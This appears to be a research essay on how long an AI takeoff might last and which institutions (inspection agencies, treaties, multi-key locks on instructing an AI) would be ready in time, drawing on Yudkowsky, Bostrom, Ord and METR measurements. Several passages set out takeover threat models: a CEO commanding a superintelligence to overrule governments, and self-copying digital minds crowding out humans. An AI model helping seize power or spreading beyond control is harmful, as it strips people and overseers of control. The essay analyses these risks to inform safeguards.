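In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a way to build a superintelligence without first designing the society it would create. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wish they were. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A follows his request without helping him.

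The AI would act where the extrapolated wishes of all humanity agree, which is what "coherent" refers to. Yudkowsky named three possible problems. A wish may be unpredictable (spread), contradict itself (muddle), or be so far from what the person thinks now that nobody could explain it to them (distance). If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

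The procedure is only a starting point, meant "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want", he wrote. A legislature or a constitution could replace it if people's extrapolated wishes favored one. He compared those who plan the details in advance to would-be revolutionaries writing constitutions in cafés for their new government. On his mailing list, people had to donate $10 to his institute to argue for 48 hours about what the AI would decide, or $1,000 to argue about it indefinitely.

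He still had to make many decisions himself, including how easily the system could change. He first proposed that people should need less agreement to block something than to bring it about. Later in the same essay he decided that this rule might not belong at the start, because it could make the programmers' mistakes too hard to undo.

He also had to decide whether to start from everyone's wishes together or from each person's separately. He chose the collective approach because a collective system can later turn itself into an individual one, but not the reverse. He admitted that if 80 per cent of people were still selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, and he saw no way to rule this out that wouldn't amount to the programmers taking over the world. The most he would consider was a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted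 outcome and could only approve it or switch the AI off.

Yudkowsky acknowledged this, writing that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and he expected the programmers' choices to make huge differences. His proposal therefore replaces a long plan for society with a shorter plan for a procedure, in which mistakes could do much more harm. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents the proposal as something to do with a very advanced AI only if one is extremely confident of being able to align that AI on complicated targets. If Christiano's doubts about current approaches are justified, nobody should have that confidence yet.

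If developers did succeed, a fast takeoff might even be gentler than a slow one. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that the word "explosion" is misleading, because the speed of takeoff is the speed at which the AI's intelligence grows, and daily life needn't change at the same rate. A well-designed system that became superintelligent overnight would disrupt life less than a series of cruder systems would over several years, because it would act with more knowledge and skill.

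Sarma is right to separate the two speeds, but careful action can also be quick. More than 150,000 people die every day, and an AI that cared about them might see good reason to hurry. Sarma also assumes that the design is correct, and grants that a slower takeoff may give people a chance to step in if the design is wrong.

He adds that agreement depends on resources, because two people who each want an apple have nothing to argue about if there are two apples. A rich enough future would settle many disputes without any planning, but wealth can't settle disputes over things only one person can have, such as the presidency.

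### Overnight, for everyone

Three invented cases show which of four plans survive: a state law that bans cultivated meat, a public fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays citizens a dividend, a treaty that requires the winner of the race to share the gains, and a rule that no single person may give a company's most powerful AI its main instructions.

In the first case, a company's AI begins to redesign itself one evening, and by morning it can outthink all of humanity. Its developers built it to work out what humanity would want and to act on that.

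The meat ban no longer has legal force. But the AI starts from people as they are, so their opinions about meat still count. It might find that nearly everyone would give up farmed animals if they knew more about farms. It might also find that people's wishes conflict and leave the decision to them, in which case the ban could remain. The fund and the treaty hardly matter, since the AI already takes account of every citizen and of both sides in the race.

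The rule about instructions may have mattered most, because the night might have ended very differently if one person could have changed the AI's goal the previous afternoon. The developers' other choices also last, including whose wishes they told the AI to consult. Under Yudkowsky's procedure, the AI consults only humans, so what people wanted on reflection would determine how much pigs count.

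The argument is strongest in this case. Almost any effort to design later institutions would have been wasted, and nobody would have much reason to mind. But someone would still have had to choose the procedure and protect it until that evening.

### Overnight, for one person

The second takeoff is just as fast, but the AI does whatever the company's chief executive tells it to, which gives her the power to overrule every government on Earth.

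The meat ban now depends on what she thinks about meat. The fund still owns its shares, but they are worth only what she allows. Dickens doubts more generally that shareholders will keep their property rights after superintelligence, and here he would be right unless she respected them. She can honour the treaty or ignore it. All three premises are true, and so is the conclusion that plans for later institutions have no effect unless she wants them to.

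Yet she could have been stopped the day before. The rule about instructions would have required her to get other people's consent, provided it worked within hours. A board that meets four times a year would not have stopped her, nor would a law that lets a court punish her afterwards. A technical lock that needs several people's keys, at least one of them held outside the company, might have stopped her. The developers could also have trained the AI to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the company's chief executive.

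Such safeguards also carry risks. The people with keys could conspire, and a government that holds a key may be the first to misuse it. Bostrom expects governments to try to nationalise any project they believe is close to takeoff. Nationalisation would put a president or a general in charge instead of the chief executive, so the limits have to apply to whoever runs the project.

### Eight months, four rivals

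In the third case, two American and two Chinese projects go through takeoff over eight months. The leader is never more than a few days ahead, and none of the four ends up able to overpower the rest.

Here the campaigners' list of tasks looks sensible. Cultivated meat still needs a regulator's approval, and the ban stays in force until the legislature repeals it, though lobbyists on both sides now have very good AI. The fund can keep paying dividends because courts still enforce share ownership. The rule about instructions is useful inside each project, but a single breach does less damage when three rivals can resist. Cotton-Barratt and Ord likewise expect an outcome with many AI systems to preserve more of the existing balance of power and be less vulnerable to the failure of any one system.

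The treaty may be the most valuable of the four plans. If Bostrom is right about takeoffs of this length, governments will have time to use an agreement that already has trained inspectors and tested equipment, but not to create one. The treaty also has to hold during the last few weeks, when progress is fastest. If one project pulls far ahead then, this case turns into one of the other two.

Institutions that survive takeoff may still not last long. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* generously assumes that takeoff is gradual, many parties hold power, the first AI systems are fairly kind, and defences against runaway AI work well. It still guesses that most biological humans would die within 10 to 80 years, and considers 80 unrealistic. Digital minds are easy to copy and change. Some would spread as widely as they could, and their descendants would inherit that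 tendency along with the resources. Once everything in the solar system was claimed, minds that spared land and sunlight for slower creatures would lose out to those that didn't.

The essay grants that superintelligent systems would probably foresee this and could agree to prevent it. But they would have to do so while those that cared were still dominant, and minds that fast might experience a year's delay as hundreds or thousands of years. The essay concludes that some permanent safeguard has to come early. Its author admits that this is a guess built on several others, but it is a reason to doubt that a takeoff without a winner is safe to leave alone.

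A commenter still preferred to muddle through, and imagined someone in 1712 who sees one of the first steam engines and wants to make sure the technology turns out well. That person might foresee ships and trains, but not everything that followed, and a detailed plan could easily have made matters worse. The comparison is a fair warning against detailed plans, but the effects of steam took well over a century to unfold, which gave the British Parliament time to pass a series of factory acts and correct its mistakes. If minds change as fast as the essay expects, a legislature might have only a single session in which to respond.

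## How the length of the takeoff changes the value of planning

If technology speeds up but legislatures, courts and treaty negotiations don't, the length of the takeoff determines which arrangements can be ready in time, and so which ones people would have to start now.

### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which everything people discovered, invented and fought over between 1925 and 2025 happens in the ten years after 1925. Pilots fly nonstop across the Pacific in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon less than four years later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb some 200 days later. Thirty colonies become independent and write constitutions within a year.

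If the Cuban Missile Crisis had unfolded ten times as fast, its thirteen days would have taken 31 hours. President Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer whose submarine captain wrongly believed that war had broken out, would have had less than an hour to talk the captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

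Technological progress ten times faster would do more than make the same events happen sooner, because people wouldn't think and talk ten times faster as well. So MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a second version, in which technology develops at its historical speed but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A committee that needed ten hours to reach agreement would take six days, even if its members did nothing else while awake.

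MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably produce a hundred years' worth of new technology in less than ten. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, because researchers there need little besides thought and computing power, while particle physics and drug development would still have to wait for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that this pace wouldn't leave people the decades they usually need to improve institutions by trial and error, but don't claim that fast progress is worse than slow progress overall.

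If technology advances at ten times the usual speed, an agency that takes three years to set up will open after thirty years' worth of change. That is like starting to write rules for air warfare in 1925, when air forces flew biplanes, and finishing in 1955, when they had hydrogen bombs.

Governments can act quickly when they have to, but earlier preparation helps. In March 1933, with the country's banks closed, the US Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act in a single day, partly because it was working from a draft that Treasury staff had prepared under the previous president.

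### Which institutions would be ready

A simple model shows when earlier work makes a difference. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It uses four quantities:

- L is the institution's lead time.
- H is the head start, the number of years between first work and the start of takeoff.
- T is how long the takeoff lasts.
- s is the chance that the institution, if it is ready by the end of takeoff, still binds whoever holds power afterwards.

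If work starts only when takeoff begins, the institution is ready only if T is at least as long as L. If work starts early, the institution is ready if H and T together are at least as long as L. An institution is worth 1 if it is ready and binding, and 0 otherwise. Early work is therefore worth s if it makes an otherwise late institution ready in time, and nothing if the institution would have been ready anyway or is late regardless.

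Suppose a government starts setting up an agency to inspect the largest data centres four years before takeoff, and the setup takes three years. A very short takeoff is more likely to leave a winner who can ignore inspectors, so s is lower for shorter takeoffs.

| Takeoff | s | Ready without early work | Ready with early work | Gain from early work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.05 | No | Yes | 0.05 |
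| One year | 0.5 | No | Yes | 0.5 |
| Five years | 0.8 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

Early work is most valuable for a takeoff of medium length. If takeoff lasts five years, the government can start work when it begins and still finish two years before it ends. If takeoff lasts a month, early work means the agency will be ready, but it will probably be powerless.

Nobody knows in advance how long takeoff will last. If the chances of the three lengths are 20, 50 and 30 per cent, the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.26. Nearly all of this comes from the one-year takeoff.

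Suppose the government starts only two and a half years before takeoff. If takeoff lasts one month, the agency still needs five more months when it ends, so early work gains nothing. If takeoff lasts a year, the agency has been ready for six months by the end. The expected gain is 0.25, so the eighteen-month delay has barely reduced it. But if the government starts 1.9 years before takeoff, the agency isn't ready until about five weeks after a one-year takeoff ends, and the expected gain drops to zero. A government that saw no harm from its first delay might easily risk a second.

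The table also mixes two effects of a short takeoff, because both T and s change from row to row. With s held at 0.5 and a four-year head start, early work is worth 0.5 in a one-month or one-year takeoff and nothing in a five-year one. So shortness alone favours early work, as long as people start soon enough, because it rules out starting later. Early work is nearly worthless for the one-month takeoff in the table only because s is 0.05. People who say that takeoff will be too short to plan for are relying on a low s, and showing that takeoff will last only a month isn't enough to establish that s is low.

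The minimum s that justifies preparation depends on the stakes. If a binding agency would be worth a hundred times its cost, preparing it for a one-month takeoff is worthwhile whenever s is above 1 per cent. If it would be worth only twice its cost, s has to be above 50 per cent. s also varies with the arrangement, and is probably higher for a technical lock than for a law that a court enforces months later.

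### What the model leaves out

An agency becomes effective gradually. If takeoff ends five weeks before the planned opening, the agency may already have trained inspectors who can do part of the job. Allowing for this would replace the sudden drop at two years with a gradual one.

AI could also shorten lead times by helping to draft regulations and train staff once takeoff is under way, though it couldn't make foreign parliaments ratify agreements. Officials could do some of the work earlier without setting up an agency. If they drafted the law, chose the equipment and then shelved the plans, they might cut the remaining lead time from three years to one. The government could then begin on the first day of a one-year takeoff and be ready at the end, with the same gain of 0.5. Because the government would create the agency only if takeoff began, this approach would suit people like Ball, who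 fear that an agency set up too early will fall into the wrong hands.

The model treats s as fixed, but planners can sometimes raise it. With a four-year head start, the agency is ready whatever the length of the takeoff, so raising s by 0.1 in all three cases adds 0.1 to the expected value, more than a third of the value gained by starting early. The model also leaves out anything the agency does during takeoff. For example, inspectors who find a hidden training run in the second month might affect who wins, even if the winner later dismisses them.

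Other omissions make early work look better than it is. The model assumes that the agency is the right one, but in the earlier example about waiting to learn more, a wrong rule did harm. If half of all agencies designed four years ahead turn out to be useless, the expected gain falls from 0.26 to 0.13, and if the failures do damage, it could fall below zero.

### Work that is worth more early

The main reason to delay is the risk of preparing for the wrong thing, as Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He called this risk nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then find that another part of the problem mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have helped more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than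 a tenth of the same research done later.

But he also thought that some kinds of work could be worth ten times as much if people did them early. One is changing course, because the longer a group heads in the wrong direction, the more effort it wastes. Another is acquiring skills or influence, which people can then use for longer. A third is recruiting people to a cause, because an hour of it might eventually produce a hundred hours of work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose sight of its aims or collapse. Money and political influence have the further advantage that people can redirect them when they find out what the real problem is.

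Ord therefore advised building up people and resources over the following decade and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He made an exception for research that would show whether a risk was credible or win the field academic respect.

In 2014 Ord expected to have plenty of time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among leading AI researchers it was 2050. In 2026, some serious forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A movement that grows by 20 per cent a year is 38 times as large after twenty years but only 1.2 times as large after one, so growth adds little over such a short period. Nearsightedness also matters less now that people can study systems close to those that may start a takeoff and can name the companies that build them. For anyone who accepts the early forecasts, the reasoning that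 favoured recruitment in 2014 now favours specific work. Ord expected the best career advice to shift in this direction over time.

Ord's last reason for starting early, which Byrnes also stressed, was serial depth, meaning that some steps can't begin until others are finished, however many people help. Ord was least sure of this reason because the business examples he knew of suggested that research needs a head start of a couple of years at most.

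Treaties can take much longer. Negotiators spent over a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention before it opened for signature in January 1993, and it didn't take effect until April 1997. During those last four years, governments had to ratify the text, and a preparatory commission had to recruit and train inspectors. In the model, that period alone would make L longer than the head start in the first example. A treaty on AI might go faster if governments were frightened enough, but most of its steps would still have to happen in order.

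### Planning without a date

The model also assumes that the government knows when takeoff will start. Nobody does, and in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of dates instead of picking one.

He uses Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks to show how wide the range is even for someone known for expecting AI soon. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 per cent chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10 per cent chance to dates after 2050. Divided by American presidential terms, the forecast came to 28 per cent for the current term, 35 for the next, 13 for the one after that and 24 for everything later. Kokotajlo's group has since moved its dates forward a good deal, but under the original forecast, a government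 that planned only for the most likely term would have ignored almost two-thirds of the probability.

Ord describes two mistakes that officials make with forecasts like this. Some pick whichever date suits them, since the experts can't rule it out. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others wait for the uncertainty to clear up, which Ord thinks probably won't happen until events are already under way, when only the bluntest responses will be left. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual among the common mistakes.

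Ord advises hedging against the early arrival of transformative AI, when people will be least prepared, by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. But he doesn't want everyone to drop their longer projects. A book takes about five years from first plan to real influence. Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a new book kept 80 per cent of the value it would have had without a deadline. He guesses that if a person's best project takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best project about half the time after they allow for AI.

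For the agency, suppose likewise that takeoff is equally likely to begin one year or four years after work starts. A one-year head start gains nothing, because the agency still isn't ready by the end of a one-month or one-year takeoff, and a five-year takeoff leaves time to set it up without the head start. A four-year head start has an expected gain of 0.26. The average across the two cases is 0.13, which may still be a good return if the agency is cheap and the danger is serious.

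Work meant for a late takeoff should also depend as little as possible on who is in office or which companies and countries lead today. Ord points out that by 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, and that different companies may be in the lead. China may be ahead in chips because American export controls pushed it to build its own industry. An agreement meant for 2035 should therefore define the companies it covers by what they do, although one meant for 2028 can reasonably be drafted around the present companies.

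Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment on the Forethought essay that the range of possible arrival dates is wide, but thought most people should concentrate on the early ones. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25 per cent within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five. He argued that early arrival is more dangerous, and easier to prepare for because less will have changed. He also expected work aimed at early dates to remain useful if AI comes late more often than work aimed at late dates would be useful if AI comes early.

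The model partly supports him on that last point. An agency that takes one year to set up will be ready in every case where one that takes three years would be, and in some others too. But a shorter lead time may mean a lower s. A president can sign an order within weeks, for example, and the next president can cancel it just as quickly.

If takeoff begins in 2027, a government that starts work in December 2026 has at most about a year's head start. An agency that takes three years to set up would then be ready before takeoff ended only if takeoff lasted two years or more. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Forethought essay complained that research on problems other than alignment almost never addresses how anyone would solve them in so little time. The best answer the commenter knew of was to pause AI development.

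### Choosing a longer takeoff

The length of the takeoff, T, is partly a matter of choice. If developers pause for a year between automating AI research and building superintelligence, the takeoff lasts a year longer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) calculates how long a pause should be if the only aim is to give people alive today the longest and best lives.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. The average person has about 40 years left to live. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, with a chance x that it kills everybody, launching would increase life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x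 below about 97 per cent.

People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. In the simplest version of the model, about 2.5 per cent of people die in each year of waiting. If the risk of catastrophe stands at 20 per cent, another year's wait is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by about two percentage points or more. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for different speeds of safety progress:

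| Proportion of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 12 months |

A long delay makes the most sense when safety work helps a moderate amount. If the work hardly helps, people die during the wait for very little gain in safety, and if it helps a great deal, a short wait is enough.

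Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the actual system to study and can use it to help with safety work. In his main scenarios, they remove risk at 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 per cent a year for the next twelve months, and much more slowly after that. At those rates, a risk of 20 per cent would fall to about 14 per cent after the first stage and to between 10 and 11 per cent after the second. The best pause ranges from nothing to about six years, and is often either a few months or a little over a year. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to human-level AI, then slow down before deploying it fully.

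The exact pause lengths are less informative than they seem. The three that keep recurring in the results (3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years) are the times at which Bostrom assumed that safety progress would slow down. It is reasonable to think that researchers will learn fastest when they first get the real system, and Hanson makes a similar point about technology in general. But nobody has data on whether the fast period would last four months or four years, and the best pause length depends heavily on that.

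Even a pause of 1.3 years could make a large difference to the inspection agency. With a one-year head start and a one-year takeoff, the agency is a year late without the pause. With the pause, takeoff ends 3.3 years after work began, so the agency is ready. If the three takeoff lengths are as likely as before, the expected gain from starting a year ahead rises from zero to 0.25. The pause might also raise s, because rivals could catch up with the leader during it.

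Moving quickly before the pause has the opposite effect. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, human-level AI would normally arrive in five years and the risk starts at 20 per cent. If developers could choose both dates freely, he finds that they should build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years. That would eliminate the agency's head start, and with a one-year takeoff the agency would still be eight months late at the end. Bostrom's calculation leaves this out because it counts the effects of time only on safety research and the years people live. Someone who thinks that laws and agencies matter can accept the advice to pause after human-level AI is built and still reject the advice to build it quickly. Bostrom thinks the arrival date is hard to change much in any case.

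In another version, researchers test the system as they go, and the riskier it is, the more often it fails the tests. The best plan is then to launch only once it has passed often enough. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. As Bostrom says, testing helps only if those in charge let the results change their decision. A company that has promised investors a launch date may launch regardless of the results, so somebody outside it may need the power to stop a launch, and a government has to create that power beforehand.

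### Whose lives count

Most of the criticism of the paper concerns Bostrom's decision to count only people already alive. The mathematician Olle Häggström found this choice out of character for Bostrom, whose earlier work on existential risk had greatly influenced him. He read the paper as a case for speeding up AI, which he called abhorrent in the present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström notes that the model sometimes recommends an immediate launch even at a 95 per cent risk of killing everyone. He doubts that many people would take that gamble for a chance of living to 1,000, and says that the paper never mentions asking them. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

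Häggström also accuses Bostrom of making a bold claim and leaving himself an easy retreat. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that surgery is the appropriate comparison, but also that its models don't by themselves support any policy. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse this moral view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a better view, and he wanted to find out what it implies.

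One critic replied that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked humanity's survival for any faint hope of immortality. Bostrom argued that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. The critic pointed to plans for storing nuclear waste for hundreds of years, and said that practically any politician would think it terrible if everyone became infertile, even if people lived out their lives happily.

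Both may be right about governments, since people can care much less about future generations than about themselves and still care a good deal. But the model gives future generations no weight at all, and even a little weight could change its results. People alive today will die during a pause. Counting more future people doesn't change the number of those deaths, but it increases the benefit of avoiding extinction. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that, for someone who counts all future generations equally, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction. People who care about their descendants should therefore usually favour a longer pause than the model implies, unless they think a long pause is likely to go wrong.

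### Pauses that go wrong

A pause in AI development might well go wrong. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. An exemption for national security could move the research from companies to militaries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while developers hold back their largest projects, so that AI advances abruptly when the pause ends. The pause would then have delayed the takeoff but shortened the dangerous part of it. A temporary pause could also turn into a permanent ban, which would deprive people of everything they hoped to gain from superintelligence.

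How likely these failures are depends partly on who pauses. The leading company could pause and use its lead over rivals to take extra precautions. This pause would need no regulator or treaty, and it would end by itself when a rival caught up. But Bostrom puts the lead at a few months, so a company acting alone can't pause for long.

A government could make every company in its territory stop for longer, though it might keep the ban for too long or itself use the technology. An agreement between the United States and China could prevent either from racing ahead while the other waits. Bostrom imagines both countries suspending large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest AI data centres are idle.

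Those inspectors also take time to train. A pause that depends on them can't begin until they are ready, and a longer slowdown, such as the ten-year one in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, would need them throughout. If training takes three years and takeoff begins in one, the two governments will at first have to rely on cruder checks, such as satellite images and records of electricity use, or hope that the leading companies slow down long enough for the inspectors to finish training.

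## How long and how decisive the takeoff is likely to be

Nobody has seen a takeoff, so estimates of its length come from models of the takeoff itself, which rest partly on guesses, and from measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research. The measurements are more reliable, but they describe the years before takeoff, so applying them to takeoff requires a further inference.

### Models of the takeoff itself

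Most models start with a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms without any additional chips. As AI researchers get better, new ideas also get harder to find. Modellers express the balance between the two as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Doublings therefore get shorter when r is above 1, stay the same length when r is 1, and get longer when r is below 1. When r is 2, for example, each takes about 71 per cent as long as the last.

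Suppose the first doubling takes three months and superintelligence is six doublings away.

| Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for all six |
|---|---|
| Takes 70% as long | 9 months |
| Takes equally long | 18 months |
| Takes 20% longer | 30 months |

Tom Davidson and Houlden wrote the best-known study of such an explosion for Forethought. They estimate the balance mainly from past trends in efficiency, meaning how much less computing power AI needs each year to perform equally well. Critics have objected that the formal presentation makes crude guesses look like evidence.

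AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, published in 2025, used a different method. Its forecasters first guessed that human researchers without any help from AI would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any human, and another 95 to get from there to superintelligence. They were extremely unsure of the second figure, with an 80 per cent range from 2.4 years to a million. They then assumed that AI would speed up the work by a factor of 25 at the start, 250 in the middle and 2,000 at the end, which cut the forecast from more than a century to about nine months.

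*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticises these speed-ups. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up part of a job can't save more time than that part took. If a tenth of the time in AI research goes on waiting for something AI can't hurry, such as a long experiment, research can go at most ten times as fast, and 114 years of work still takes more than eleven years. A 250-fold speed-up requires the waiting to be less than 0.4 per cent of the total time.

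The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model partly accounts for this by treating computing power for experiments as a separate input that can run short. The model focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. With the median settings, if only taste were improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of the simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17 per cent they speed up at least as sharply as the 2025 forecast assumed. The full model also lets the supply of chips grow, so its takeoffs are shorter than these figures alone suggest. The results range from a takeoff of a few months to one that stalls until more computing power arrives.

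Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, then adjusted the results using his own judgement. He gave a 30 per cent chance that the path from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take less than a year, and 60 per cent that it would take less than three, compared with the model's 26 and 43 per cent. He raised the second figure more because the model leaves out AI's effect on designing and making chips. He also thought that laboratories with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments, which is a partial answer to the argument from Amdahl's law.

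These are the most direct estimates of takeoff duration available, but the people who made them have limited trust in them. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, wrote that he trusted the model less on the speed of takeoff than on its date. In the model, early takeoffs tend to be short, since whatever makes AI useful to researchers before full automation also helps afterwards. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this is right, and suggested that a late takeoff might be extremely fast because so many chips would have accumulated by then.

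### The speed-up inside Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence so far that AI can speed up its own development. According to The Indian Express, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Training runs hadn't grown faster than usual, so extra computing power doesn't explain the change. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but called that figure uncertain. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own.

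If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure and say it surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November. They also cite Davidson's toy model, which puts superintelligence about a year away if software alone can drive the explosion. That year includes any time left before takeoff begins, so the takeoff would last less than a year.

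The same study contains a hint that AI's speed-up may be limited. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company's overall progress had less than doubled. If AI made some of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, a 1.7-fold overall gain would mean that it had sped up about 45 per cent of the work. Even if AI then did that share instantly, the overall pace could reach only about 1.8 times the pace without AI.

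This calculation probably makes the limit look stricter than it is. People tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, and the 1.9-fold figure covers a year in which staff mostly had weaker models. A few months earlier, they had reported only half the gain. AI may also take over work that it can't yet do. METR saw no convincing evidence that a major bottleneck would arise over the next year, which counts against a limit so close to the present pace.

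But outsiders can't check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up could give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. His reason is a serious one, but the redactions leave the public without the evidence that would best show whether a takeoff would last months or many years.

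### OpenAI's loss curve

Another measurement comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

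GPT-4, released in 2023, scored about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a score of about 0.76. Moving from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but takes just under one at the new rate.

According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI credits the gains mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. It doesn't describe them as the start of a runaway process. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that doesn't involve automation. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years' worth of ordinary human research all at once, using computing power it hadn't been able to exploit before. This fits well with the observation in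 Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz also reports Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, but doubts it himself.

If gw is right, much of the drop was a one-off, and the steep line will flatten once OpenAI has finished catching up. Loss also doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, and that curve falls over time too. The loss figures are therefore weaker evidence of a short takeoff than METR's study, which tried to separate AI's contribution from other factors.

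### Reasons to expect a longer takeoff

Anthropic's gains came from people working with AI. A takeoff needs AI that can do the research with little human help, and the results from AI working that way have been much less impressive.

In July 2026, METR tested how much AI models could improve on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers had made 82 improvements, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models the same task, starting from a highly tuned version and allowing each up to $10,000 a run. Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5 per cent faster, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1 per cent. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain costs around $2,500 when people do the work, so $10,000 of human work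 would have made training about 4 per cent faster. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the AI models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original.

Stronger models have come out since, and METR called its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. But the test could also overstate AI's abilities. METR (2026) warned that agents may do well on toy problems and still be unable to improve the highly tuned algorithms that leading companies use.

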